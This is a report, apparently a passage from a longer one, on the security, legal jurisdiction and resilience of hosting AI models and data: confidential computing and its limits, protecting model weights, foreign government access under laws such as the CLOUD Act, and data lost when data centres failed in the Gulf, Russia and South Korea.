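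Other proposals from 2026 leave this weakness in place and try to establish who is looking after the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar certificate that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to a check. Binding such a certificate to one processor prevents someone from passing off a server in a garage as one in a cloud company's data centre. But Sakurai's design explicitly does not cover attackers who can reach the named organisation's own machines, so it still depends on that organisation to keep them out.

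### Does encryption make location irrelevant?

People who sell or buy encrypted services sometimes say that it no longer matters where the servers are. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The provider encrypts every stored copy and every transfer.
2. The hardware also protects data during the calculation, so nobody at the site can read them.
3. The customer can check from a distance that the machine receiving its data works this way.
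4. People can do no harm with data they cannot read.
5. So it makes no difference to security where the machine is.

Encryption of stored copies and transfers is the most solid protection, at least for the main copies. The copies left unencrypted tend to be ones nobody planned for. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some AI developers' staff still had weights on their laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. A hospital may carefully encrypt its retrieval store but write every conversation to an unprotected log.

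Confidential computing protects data during processing, but only where someone has turned it on. A regional endpoint guarantees only where processing happens, and doesn't by itself include this protection. When turned on, confidential computing is good at keeping out the operator's software but much weaker against a person who can attach a device to the server.

Before October 2025, remote checking looked like the strongest step. Bronk and colleagues point out that even a genuine Intel report does not identify the company operating the machine. If the report is forged, it is no evidence that the protection exists. Certificates of ownership would partly fix this by showing the customer whose building security it relies on.

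Someone at the site can also damage data they cannot read. They can destroy an encrypted retrieval store, or replace it with an older encrypted copy if the software does not check for this. The hospital's chatbot might then give doctors last year's dosing guideline.

So only a narrower conclusion follows. If the hospital uses confidential computing in a well-guarded building, it has much less to fear from the operator's remote administrators, whatever country they work in, but it still needs to trust the people who can open the server. Against that risk, a tightly run data centre in Ireland could easily be safer than a rented cabinet in a shared office building in Toronto. The country matters here mainly because it affects who guards the building and whom they answer to.

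### A closed model in the customer's own building

A hospital can control who has physical access to the machines running a model by hosting it in its own building. This is straightforward if the developer has published the weights, because there is no reason to keep the hospital's copy secret. With a closed model, hosting it at the hospital protects the hospital's data but exposes the developer's weights to people who can reach the machines there.

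Suppose a developer agrees to install its best model on servers in the Canadian hospital's basement. The patients' notes no longer go to the developer or a cloud company, but the hospital's technicians now have a key to a room that holds a complete copy of the model's weights. The developer therefore depends on the hospital's physical security to protect them.

Confidential computing seems well suited to this situation. Asad and Grunseid point out that running a model on somebody else's machines exposes the secrets of both the data's owner and the model's owner. The developer could send the hospital encrypted weights and release the key only after the hospital's server proved that it was running approved software in protected mode. The hospital would supply the notes, and neither party could read the other's material through ordinary software.

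However, the customer meets every condition of the TEE.fail attack. It controls the operating system, can open the case, and can work unobserved for as long as it likes. A dishonest employee could use a forged report to make the developer's system release the key to an unprotected machine, and then copy the weights. Chuang and colleagues did not report stealing a commercial model this way, but a system that releases keys based on a valid report would be vulnerable.

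The hospital and the developer also stand to lose different things. Someone who breaks into the hospital's basement can steal one hospital's notes, but also the same weights the developer sells to everybody. Stolen weights can run anywhere, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions on use. Each additional customer that keeps a copy on its premises adds another place from which the weights could leak.

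The developer has a few ways to reduce the risk, all with drawbacks:

- It could send a sealed machine that resists opening. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss enclosures that destroy the chip when they detect tampering, though as something that still needed development.
- It could post its own guards, which is plausible for a defence ministry and absurd for most hospitals.
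- It could split the model and keep some of the layers on its own servers. Activations computed from the patients' notes would then leave the building, which is what the hospital was trying to avoid.
- It could install only an older or smaller model whose theft it can afford.

Scher and Thiergart consider a similar problem for governments that want to test each other's models without revealing secrets. They think confidential computing could let both sides approve the software and keep their own data hidden, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The 2025 attacks suggest that this warning was too mild, because a hobbyist could afford the equipment.

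A reasonable rule for now is that on-premises installation suits a customer whose data are more sensitive than the model. A developer usually considers its most capable closed model more sensitive than the customer's data, so it has a strong reason to keep the weights in a few buildings it can guard.

### Guarding the weights in a few places

RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five categories of increasing skill and resources, and gave developers five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection needed against each category. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. Thiergart associates SL3 with organised cybercriminals and insiders, and SL5 with a state's top-priority operation.

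The security levels concern the theft of weights, and RAND left training data, source code and the misuse of legitimate access outside its scope. A data centre could therefore reach SL5 and still protect a hospital's logs poorly. In its estimates, RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic organisations.

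In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. This was a personal estimate, since the companies did not publish their levels, and it is now a year and a half old.

Work on turning the levels into standards has sped up since then. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of requirements for the top level. It contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan and are harder to change later than software. A company cannot move a data centre away from a public road, for example. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on this standard, on a separate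 SL3 standard from RAND, and on a security framework for AI data centres from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Official guidance on physical security is less advanced. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort. Those are most of the factors that determine whether someone with a small device in their pocket can reach a server.

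RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes the few-buildings approach furthest. It proposes facilities built only to run finished models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology. But they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not easily suit a hospital chatbot that staff use all day to search documents they keep updating.

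Concentrating weights in a few places creates a security risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the largest training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, because they hold weights, proprietary algorithms and training data together. One successful intrusion could take all three. Even so, fewer sites are probably better for secrecy, since a developer can afford far more guards and inspections per building, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. But with fewer sites, an accident at one affects more users.

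Customers, however, want closed models to run in more regions, and each region where a developer promises to run one needs its own guarded copy of the weights. A hospital that asks for a Canadian option so that patients' notes travel less far is asking for another copy, which can increase the number of people in a position to steal the model.

A guarded building also protects a model's weights better than the ideas behind them. In a follow-up to its 2024 report, RAND notes that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, but not ideas. Those are in code, documents, conversations and the memories of employees, who leave the building every day.

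## Access compelled by governments

Guards at a data centre can stop a burglar, but they have no reason to stop the operator's own engineer from copying data that a court has ordered the company to hand over. If a Canadian hospital's patient notes are held in Ireland, for example, they could be copied this way and the hospital might never hear about it.

### Whose permission is missing

Access is unauthorised when someone entitled to refuse it has not agreed to it, so the term is unclear without knowing who is entitled to refuse. For the hospital's notes, that could include the patient, the hospital, the operator and the governments of Canada, Ireland and the United States.

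If an American judge issues a warrant to the American company that runs the Irish servers, American law allows the company to copy the notes and can punish it for refusing. European law probably forbids the copying. Richard's (2025) report for the French Senate, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, explains that Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.

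The hospital chose an American company, and cloud contracts usually let the provider disclose data when the law requires it. But the patient signed no such contract, so whether the hospital agreed does not settle the matter either.

The term "unauthorised access" is clearer when it specifies whose permission is missing. From the hospital's side, access is unauthorised when neither the hospital nor the law of the countries where it works and keeps its data allows it. By this standard, a Canadian warrant is authorised even if the hospital objects, but an American warrant with no treaty behind it is not, even though the operator may have had no lawful way to refuse. If a valid order from any state were enough, every government could authorise its own spying by passing a law. If the customer always had to agree, a properly supervised search of a murder suspect's chat logs would be classed with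 burglary.

### Territory and nationality

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority. Richardson and colleagues use two of them to explain who can give orders about a data centre. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Ireland and the United States can therefore both make rules about the hospital's server at the same time, Ireland because the server is there and the United States because an American company runs it.

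A state can apply its own idea of unauthorised access to people who act from abroad. In *United States v. Ivanov* (D. Conn., 2001), Aleksey Ivanov, charged with computer fraud and extortion, argued that American law could not apply because he had been in Russia at the time of the alleged offences. The judge refused to dismiss the charges. A French prosecutor could use similar reasoning against an administrator in Seattle who copied French patients' records.

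A valid claim does not by itself give a government control of a machine. According to Richardson and colleagues, control depends on whether the government can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates and what international agreements exist.

Police have two main legal tools, and only one depends on where the data are. A search warrant allows officers to enter a place. The Canadian lawyer David Fraser writes in privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) that if Canada's federal police, the RCMP, took an Ontario warrant to an office in Paris, French police would probably arrest them. A production order instead requires a person or company within the court's jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, wherever they are. An American warrant for cloud data works like a production order despite its name, because investigators serve it on the provider, which collects the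 data. To obtain cloud data, a government therefore needs authority over the company that controls the data more than over the building where they are stored.

The traditional alternative is a mutual legal assistance treaty. Michael Geist's blog (2026) describes the steps for Canadian police. The RCMP sends its request to Canada's Department of Justice, which passes it to its foreign counterpart. The foreign government then gets an order from one of its own courts and serves it on the company. The process is slow, but it removes the conflict of laws because the country where the company operates has reviewed the request and authorised the access itself.

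### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data held abroad. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act before the Supreme Court ruled.

The Act's central provision, as quoted in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, applies to any provider of an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service", which roughly means companies that carry messages or sell storage and processing to the public. These providers must meet their existing duties to preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications, and any other information about a customer, within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the information is inside or outside the United States.

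The section refers to duties set out elsewhere in the same chapter of American law and removes location as a ground for refusing to comply. It gives investigators no new reason to demand data. As Richard notes, they still need a warrant to get content, and an American judge must first find reasonable grounds to think that the information will be evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. They can get names and billing records with less than a warrant.

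"Control" is the broadest of the three words. A company may control files on a server it has never operated if it can tell a subsidiary to send them. According to Richard's report, the Act can cover data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and even by foreign companies with American customers. A headquarters outside the United States therefore does not fully protect a company that does business there.

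A provider can argue that it doesn't control the data, or that the warrant is too broad or lacks sufficient grounds. It can also argue that compliance would break another country's law, and the CLOUD Act created a procedure for this in section 2703(h). Within 14 days, the provider can ask the court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes two things:

- The customer is not an American citizen or permanent resident and does not live in the United States.
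- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

The judge then weighs the interests of both countries, among other things, and may still uphold the order. A government qualifies only if it has a data-sharing agreement in force with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain and Australia made the first two such agreements. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on the older doctrine of comity, under which courts should give weight to other states' laws and interests but judges have a lot of discretion.

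Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the collection of foreigners' data from American providers without an individual warrant, even if the servers are abroad. Executive Order 12333 covers intelligence collection abroad, including in bulk. People often wrongly attribute these American intelligence powers to the CLOUD Act, and even official documents confuse them. The Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, a summary of a French Senate inquiry, says that FISA and the CLOUD Act both let the government demand data with a judge's authorisation. Richard, writing for the same chamber five months later, distinguishes the warrant that the CLOUD Act requires from FISA's warrantless collection. The difference matters to the hospital because its provider can contest a warrant before a judge but may not be able to say whether it has received a FISA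 demand.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China's 2017 law is much less specific. Article 7, as Richard quotes it, requires citizens and companies to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 10 requires the intelligence services to use the necessary means to carry out their work inside and outside the country.

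The opening summary of Richard's report joins the two articles with an ellipsis, which makes companies appear obliged to help "inside and outside the country". The fuller quotation later in the report shows that those words describe the work of the intelligence services. The claim that a Chinese company must hand over data from its servers abroad is therefore an inference from the two articles together. The inference is reasonable, and an earlier Senate inquiry into TikTok also drew it, but the inquiry presented such handovers as something to fear rather than an established practice.

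Neither article, as quoted, mentions a judge, a category of data or a way to object. A reader can tell from section 2713 roughly which records it covers and what an investigator must show. Article 7 is much less clear on both points, so a hospital using a Chinese operator has to judge the risk mainly from how it expects the Chinese government to behave.

Democracies also claim access to data held abroad. According to Richard, India's 2023 data protection law can require organisations outside the country to give personal data to the state on grounds such as security or public order. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, pointed to the EU's e-evidence regulation at a French parliamentary hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). The regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider directly to produce evidence, wherever the data are stored.

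### Which parts of an AI tool an order can reach

Section 2713 comes from law about email and file storage, so how it applies to AI is partly a matter of interpretation. The doctor's questions and the model's answers are the easiest case because they are either the contents of communications or information about a customer. The provider has to disclose them if it receives a valid order and still has them. The same applies to a retrieval store that the provider hosts, which may contain years of letters.

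How long the provider keeps logs therefore matters at least as much as where it keeps them. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so an investigator who asks for them later may find nothing. For customers with OpenAI's stricter logging controls, there may be no logs at all. But the section also covers duties to preserve data, so an order can stop a provider from deleting what it already has.

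If a hospital trains a model further on its own patient letters and stores the weights with a cloud company, those weights are probably covered too, because the provider holds them for a customer and the phrase "other information pertaining to a customer" is broad. Investigators who want one patient's letter would normally ask for the letter, but if the hospital has deleted it, the weights might be the only place where some of its text survives.

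If a developer keeps the weights of its main model on its own machines, section 2713 doesn't seem to apply, because the file does not concern any customer. The government would need some other power, such as an ordinary search warrant or subpoena addressed to the developer. But developers often rent machines from a cloud company. The weights are then a file stored for a customer, so the section could apply. Article 7 of the Chinese law is not limited to customers' data, so its duty to assist could cover weights wherever they are stored, as well as source code or an engineer's knowledge of how to run the model.

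European protection also depends on whether the data is personal. Model weights from which no personal data can be extracted fall outside the GDPR, but the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign authorities from accessing non-personal data held in the Union when that would conflict with European law.

A government that orders a company to hand over logs can learn about the people in them, perhaps a single patient, while one that obtains a model's weights can run or study the whole model. Governments have ordered email providers and phone companies to hand over logs for years, and the legal safeguards for these orders were designed for cases with a named suspect and a specific crime. Those safeguards do not suit orders for weights very well, because there is usually no suspect whose guilt the weights would help prove.

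### How many data centres have a foreign operator

An operator's nationality would matter little if most data centres had local operators. Richardson and colleagues set out to measure this outside the United States. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked the sources by hand rather than relying on the AI's summaries, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of investment.

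| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country (China not counted here) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The Chinese figures include Chinese companies' projects in China. Outside China, those companies ran 6% of projects and 1% of investment.

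American companies' projects are larger than most, both overall and among those reported to involve AI. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the 46% elsewhere, the United States has some claim to jurisdiction over about 76% of the total, or about 80% for AI.

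These numbers are rough. Investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, although the costs of land, labour and imported equipment vary by country, and the investment in many projects was unknown. Chinese projects are probably undercounted, which would make the American share look too large. Unidentified operators have the opposite effect, because the 76% counts them all as non-American. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of investment outside the United States. The search question was specifically about partnerships with large companies, so it may have turned up more American-run projects than a neutral question would have.

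Cloud market shares suggest that the broad picture is right, at least in Europe. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French parliamentary inquiry that heard de Bilbao, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market, while Richard's report gives 63% for three American companies. Both figures measure sales of cloud services rather than data centres, but they are still relevant because a hospital that rents a model is buying a cloud service.

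### "Our data are stored here, so foreign governments cannot reach them"

Storing data in a country protects it from access compelled by foreign governments only if every copy is in that country. Anyone able to retrieve the data must also be outside the authority of foreign governments, or be prevented by local law from obeying them.

The first condition often fails for ordinary technical reasons, such as a log or an uploaded PDF that a regional promise doesn't cover. But a careful provider can come close to meeting it. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, Pierre Lagarde, Microsoft's technical director for the public sector in France, told the French Senate's inquiry that since January 2025 European customers' data had not left the EU in storage, in transit or during processing, and that the company guaranteed this by contract.

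Even if that promise holds, the second condition can fail. Lagarde and Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, appeared at a hearing that the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) scheduled for 10 June. According to the Sénat's summary, the inquiry asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He answered, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it).

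Carniaux did not say that Microsoft had handed anything over, though much of the press treated his answer as a confession. He was asked for a promise about all future orders, and an honest answer from any company subject to American law would have been the same. PPC Land quotes him as adding that Microsoft's contracts commit it to resisting requests that are not well founded. Microsoft did not contradict itself by promising complete residency and refusing to promise immunity at the same hearing.

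A Canadian case suggests that choosing a provider from one's own country may not be enough to prevent foreign governments from compelling access to data if the provider also operates abroad.

OVHcloud is a French cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary. On 19 April 2024, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order for information linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The order named both the subsidiary and the French parent, and covered subscriber details and metadata but not the content of communications. The RCMP wanted the information for a national security investigation.

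The parent company objected that it did not operate in Canada and that the subsidiary did not control the records. It also cited a French "blocking statute" that forbids such disclosures outside official treaties. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* reports penalties of up to six months in prison and €90,000 for violating the statute, while refusing the Canadian order risked contempt of court. OVH offered to preserve the data so that the police could get it through the treaty between Canada and France, and France promised to speed up the request.

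On 25 September 2025 the court published its decision upholding the order against both companies. According to Fraser's account on privacylawyer.ca, the judge found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because OVH runs data centres there and its website presents the group as one global business. The judge also found that the subsidiary had enough control over the records, partly because it had previously helped police with an IP address in Germany. The French law applied, but the judge saw no real risk of prosecution, since France rarely enforces it. The judge ruled that police could use a production order instead of the treaty, and that national security outweighed comity.

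Fraser thinks nearly every step of this reasoning is wrong. The idea of a virtual presence comes from a 2018 case in which Craigslist had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, while OVH's parent refused. Although a parent company can usually demand records from its subsidiary, the subsidiary has no such power over its parent, and past help doesn't prove otherwise. Fraser also notes that under Canada's Criminal Code, production orders have effect "throughout Canada", with no mention of foreign companies. Congress, by contrast, wrote "within or outside of the United States" into section 2713.

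The argument about control is persuasive, at least for the subsidiary. The ruling against the parent has more support from earlier cases. *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, by the law firm McMillan, describes an order against Snapchat for data stored abroad. The court relied on the company's "real and substantial connection" with Canada through its services and its Toronto office. Yet a March 2026 post on Michael Geist's blog still stated that a Canadian production order has no force abroad, and that Google, which is based in California, has no legal obligation to obey one. These positions are hard to reconcile, and Canadian law on the point looks unsettled. In December 2025, Fraser understood that the OVH case was under appeal.

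The OVH case also tests the third condition, that local law will prevent the company from obeying. French law forbade disclosure, and the French government confirmed this, but a foreign judge still ordered the company to comply. A blocking statute gives the company an argument in the foreign court. That argument is stronger if the home state regularly punishes violations, because the company can show that it would be punished for obeying.

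The owner of the data can also try to use encryption to leave the provider with nothing readable to hand over. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale's inquiry that Microsoft cannot supply data when the customer alone holds the encryption keys. Google's representative said that the company responds to judges even if the material is unusable. But according to Richard, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does not consider encryption sufficient protection against foreign orders, notably because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. An ordinary chatbot must also process text in readable form. France therefore also restricts who may own and run the servers that hold its most sensitive public data.

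Storing data domestically still offers some protection, because foreign police cannot simply enter the building and seize the disks. If the provider also does no business in their country, they usually have to request the data through a treaty, and a local court decides whether to grant the request. Domestic storage therefore gives the most protection to a hospital that runs its own servers with its own staff, and much less to one that rents space in a local building from a multinational.

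### How often providers hand data over

Cloud companies reply that governments hardly ever compel this kind of access. In May 2026, representatives of Amazon, Microsoft and Google testified under oath to the French National Assembly's inquiry.

Arnaud David of AWS said the company had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to a request, even a secret one. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that for private companies there had been one case in the previous three years. She didn't say where the company was. A year earlier, according to PPC Land, Carniaux had told the Senate that Microsoft's reports showed no European company affected in recent years. The case de Bilbao mentioned may have come later, or she and Carniaux may have been counting different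 things. Microsoft has also committed to contesting every request in court, and de Bilbao said it had won a case in an American federal court over a FISA order.

If these statements are accurate, a typical hospital faces a very small risk of an American order for its chatbot's data, surely smaller than its risk of a burglary or a stolen password. But Amazon's and Microsoft's claims cover organisations, not people with personal accounts. None of the companies told the hearing how many requests they had received for European organisations' data, so nobody can calculate what share succeeded.

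Intelligence demands are the largest gap in what the companies disclose. Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, said that American law lets the company publish FISA figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff know nothing more precise. Latombe said he could not see how Amazon and Microsoft could give exact counts if some demands were secret. Neither company resolved this at the hearing. Amazon's answer relied partly on hardware that it says stops its staff from reading customers' data. That would explain why Amazon had nothing to disclose, but not how it could report on secret demands.

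The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked what the companies would do if an American judge upheld an order and no appeal remained. Google said it obeys the law and cooperates with judges in the countries where it operates. Microsoft and Amazon talked about their past record and technical safeguards but did not say whether they would comply. Chatelain took this to mean that they would, and she is probably right, since a company with most of its staff and assets in the United States cannot defy a final order there for long.

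Requests from a customer's own government are far more common. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France, including judicial and administrative demands, and answers 80% of them. Most of the rest fail because the content is gone, the account is closed or the request is badly worded. That is about 12,000 answers a year, compared with a single corporate case in three years at Microsoft. The figures cover different companies and kinds of customer, so the ratio means little, but police in the patient's own country are by far the most likely authorities to ask for the data. Storing the notes in that country makes it easier for them to get an order that the provider has to obey.

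## Service and data lost when a site fails

A hospital that keeps its records in one country, so that fewer governments can demand them, may end up keeping them in one building. If that building burns down, the hospital can lose the records altogether.

### Interruption and permanent loss

If the power fails at the Irish data centre, the Canadian hospital's chatbot stops until the power comes back. If a fire destroys the only copy of the retrieval store, the documents are permanently lost. Standby machines that can take over (failover) shorten an interruption, but only another copy of the data prevents permanent loss. A hospital can easily have one without the other, such as a spare server with no data on it, or a full copy of the documents and no machine to run the chatbot.

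The usual arrangements, built from a cloud region's separately powered zones, achieve roughly the following.

| Arrangement | If one zone fails | If the whole region fails | If someone deletes data by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one zone | Service stops, and data may be gone | The same | Data are gone |
| Live copies in several zones | Service usually continues | Service stops, and data may be gone | The other copies usually go too |
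| Live copies in several zones and a backup in another region | Service usually continues | Service stops until the customer restores the backup | The customer restores an earlier version |
| Live copies in two regions | Service usually continues | Service usually continues | The other copies usually go too |

A backup lacks any changes made after it was taken. If the hospital backs up its retrieval store at midnight and the building burns at six in the evening, it loses 18 hours of changes. Live copies are at most slightly out of date, but they repeat a mistaken deletion almost at once, so a careful customer wants backups too. A live second region is expensive, particularly for AI, because the customer pays for GPUs that are idle most of the time.

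Ordinary equipment faults can also cause data loss when they happen faster than the data can be copied. Yandex Cloud, part of the Russian internet company Yandex, designed its network disks to survive the loss of two servers in a group. When one fails, the system starts copying that server's data to others. Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы при работе с дисками 19 июня 2020 года* (2020) describes a morning when three servers in one group failed within 90 minutes, before the copying had finished. Some customers lost data. Databases with copies in several zones could not save new data for a few minutes, but they lost nothing.

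Failover can also fail, because it often depends on starting new machines. AWS's Tokyo region had nearly six hours of trouble on the night of 11 November 2026, mostly in one zone, according to the company's incident log (AWS, 2026). Machines that were already running kept working, but many attempts to start new ones failed. Customers with spare machines running in another zone faced little risk, while those that planned to start replacements in the affected zone had to wait or go elsewhere.

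### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

AWS has a region with three zones in the United Arab Emirates and another region in Bahrain. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged data centres in both regions.

On the afternoon of 1 March, local time, AWS lost power in one UAE zone. At first it said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power, including the generators. For the rest of that day the zones worked much as AWS had intended. Its main storage service, S3, which keeps data across several zones and can survive the total loss of one, ran normally. However, commands for managing networks failed, and customers who moved to the other two zones had more trouble getting machines.

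About 17 hours after its first notice, AWS opened an incident for a zone in Bahrain. Three minutes later it reported new trouble in the UAE, which turned out to be the loss of a second zone. S3 could not withstand the loss of two of the region's three zones, and many attempts to read or save files failed. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the third zone, where existing machines kept running. Nearly 36 hours after the first notice, AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had struck close to one in Bahrain. Water from the firefighting had added to the damage.

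The Stack reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was unavailable because of a regional IT disruption, though the bank did not name AWS. AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Customers without such backups had to get their data out of a damaged region, where AWS acknowledged in a 4 March notice, quoted in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), that its own backup and migration tools were not working properly. By then customers could retrieve newly saved files from S3, but many older ones remained inaccessible until AWS repaired the buildings.

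The outlook for Bahrain got worse over two months. On 2 March AWS expected repairs to take at least a day. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a series of notices from a company that runs databases on AWS, says that by 26 March customers could not modify their databases in Bahrain. This left them a little over three weeks after the first damage to leave. By 1 April the databases were not operating at all, and MongoDB could not recover data held only there. AWS says most customers left before it lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. At the end of April it expected recovery to take several months.

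On 15 September AWS said it could not recover some of the data. In the UAE, it could not restore data that customers had stored only in the first zone to fail, but it was still working on the other two zones. In Bahrain, it could not restore data stored only in that region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* quotes both statements. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS said it had exhausted every option in Bahrain, where the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

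A customer in the UAE who had spread data over three zones might still recover it, but one in Bahrain who had done the same, following the standard advice for surviving an accident, lost it unless there was also a copy outside the country. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure of the usual redundancy to simultaneous physical damage at several sites. Engineers used to joke that only a meteor could take out an entire region, according to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*.

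AWS has not said how much data customers lost in the UAE. It says most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy (full UAE statement in Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*). MongoDB had expected customers with databases in several regions to see little or no effect.

In the first week of March, nobody could have known whether the Bahrain outage was temporary or permanent. A customer who read "at least a day" and waited for the power to return acted fairly reasonably but may have lost everything. When a site is physically damaged, it seems safer to assume that the data will not be recovered and to copy whatever is still readable.

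### Yandex and Daejeon

Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026. According to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*, the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and the one in Kaluga lost several modules. The damage interrupted payments, food delivery, music and the websites of companies that rented Yandex's servers. Restoring the key services took until the end of the month.

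How much data people lost depended on how many copies existed. Yandex Disk, a photo and file storage service, kept copies of each file at different sites. Engineers spent weeks rebuilding racks of drives and piecing damaged files together. By 30 November they had restored access to 99.99% of the data and had confirmed no cases in which every copy of a file was lost, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

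Business customers of Yandex Cloud did worse. Yandex recovered 97.16% of their data and said the rest was unrecoverable because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on its platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. The company did not disclose how many customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Before the strikes, customers had to turn on backups themselves, but Yandex now does this by default for new virtual machines. This change is inexpensive and probably one of the more useful ones.

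Yandex also built a new zone in 13 days, a job that it says normally takes months. Replacing the equipment will take longer, and an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) thought deliveries could take up to six months. In the meantime, Yandex's taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message. A hospital could similarly prepare for an outage by keeping its treatment guidelines somewhere doctors can read them without the chatbot.

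The South Korean outage began with a battery fire, not an attack. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery in the backup power supply caught fire while workers were moving the equipment at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon. The fire and the emergency shutdown took 647 government systems offline, including postal banking and mobile identity cards.

Most of those systems were interrupted, some for a long time, but eventually came back. The fire also destroyed about 858 terabytes of files on G-Drive, an online drive where civil servants kept their work, and the government had no copy elsewhere. Officials said the system was too large to back up, which is hard to accept, since 858 terabytes would fit on a few dozen large hard drives. The South Korean government owned the data, ran the building and kept everything in the country, but this extensive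 control did not protect the files from the fire.

### Effects on AI services

Much more is known about the effects on banks and shops than on AI. AWS lists SageMaker, its service for building and running machine-learning models, among the services disrupted in the UAE. *Russia reports a major Yandex Cloud outage following an attack* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, lists the programming interface for Yandex's language model, YandexGPT, among the affected services, along with tools for recognising speech and text. UNN cautioned that the direct link between the attack and these faults needed independent confirmation.

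No developer appears to have reported losing a major model in any of these events. This is to be expected, since a developer that runs a model in several regions has a complete copy of the weights in each. The parts of an AI tool most likely to be lost are those belonging to a single customer, such as its retrieval store, conversation logs and any weights it has fine-tuned on its own data. After a strike on its region, a hospital might have the same model running elsewhere within an hour, but no guidelines or letters for it to search.

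The UAE disruption also affected AWS's key management service, so a hospital that kept its only encryption key there might have been unable to open even an intact backup in Europe.

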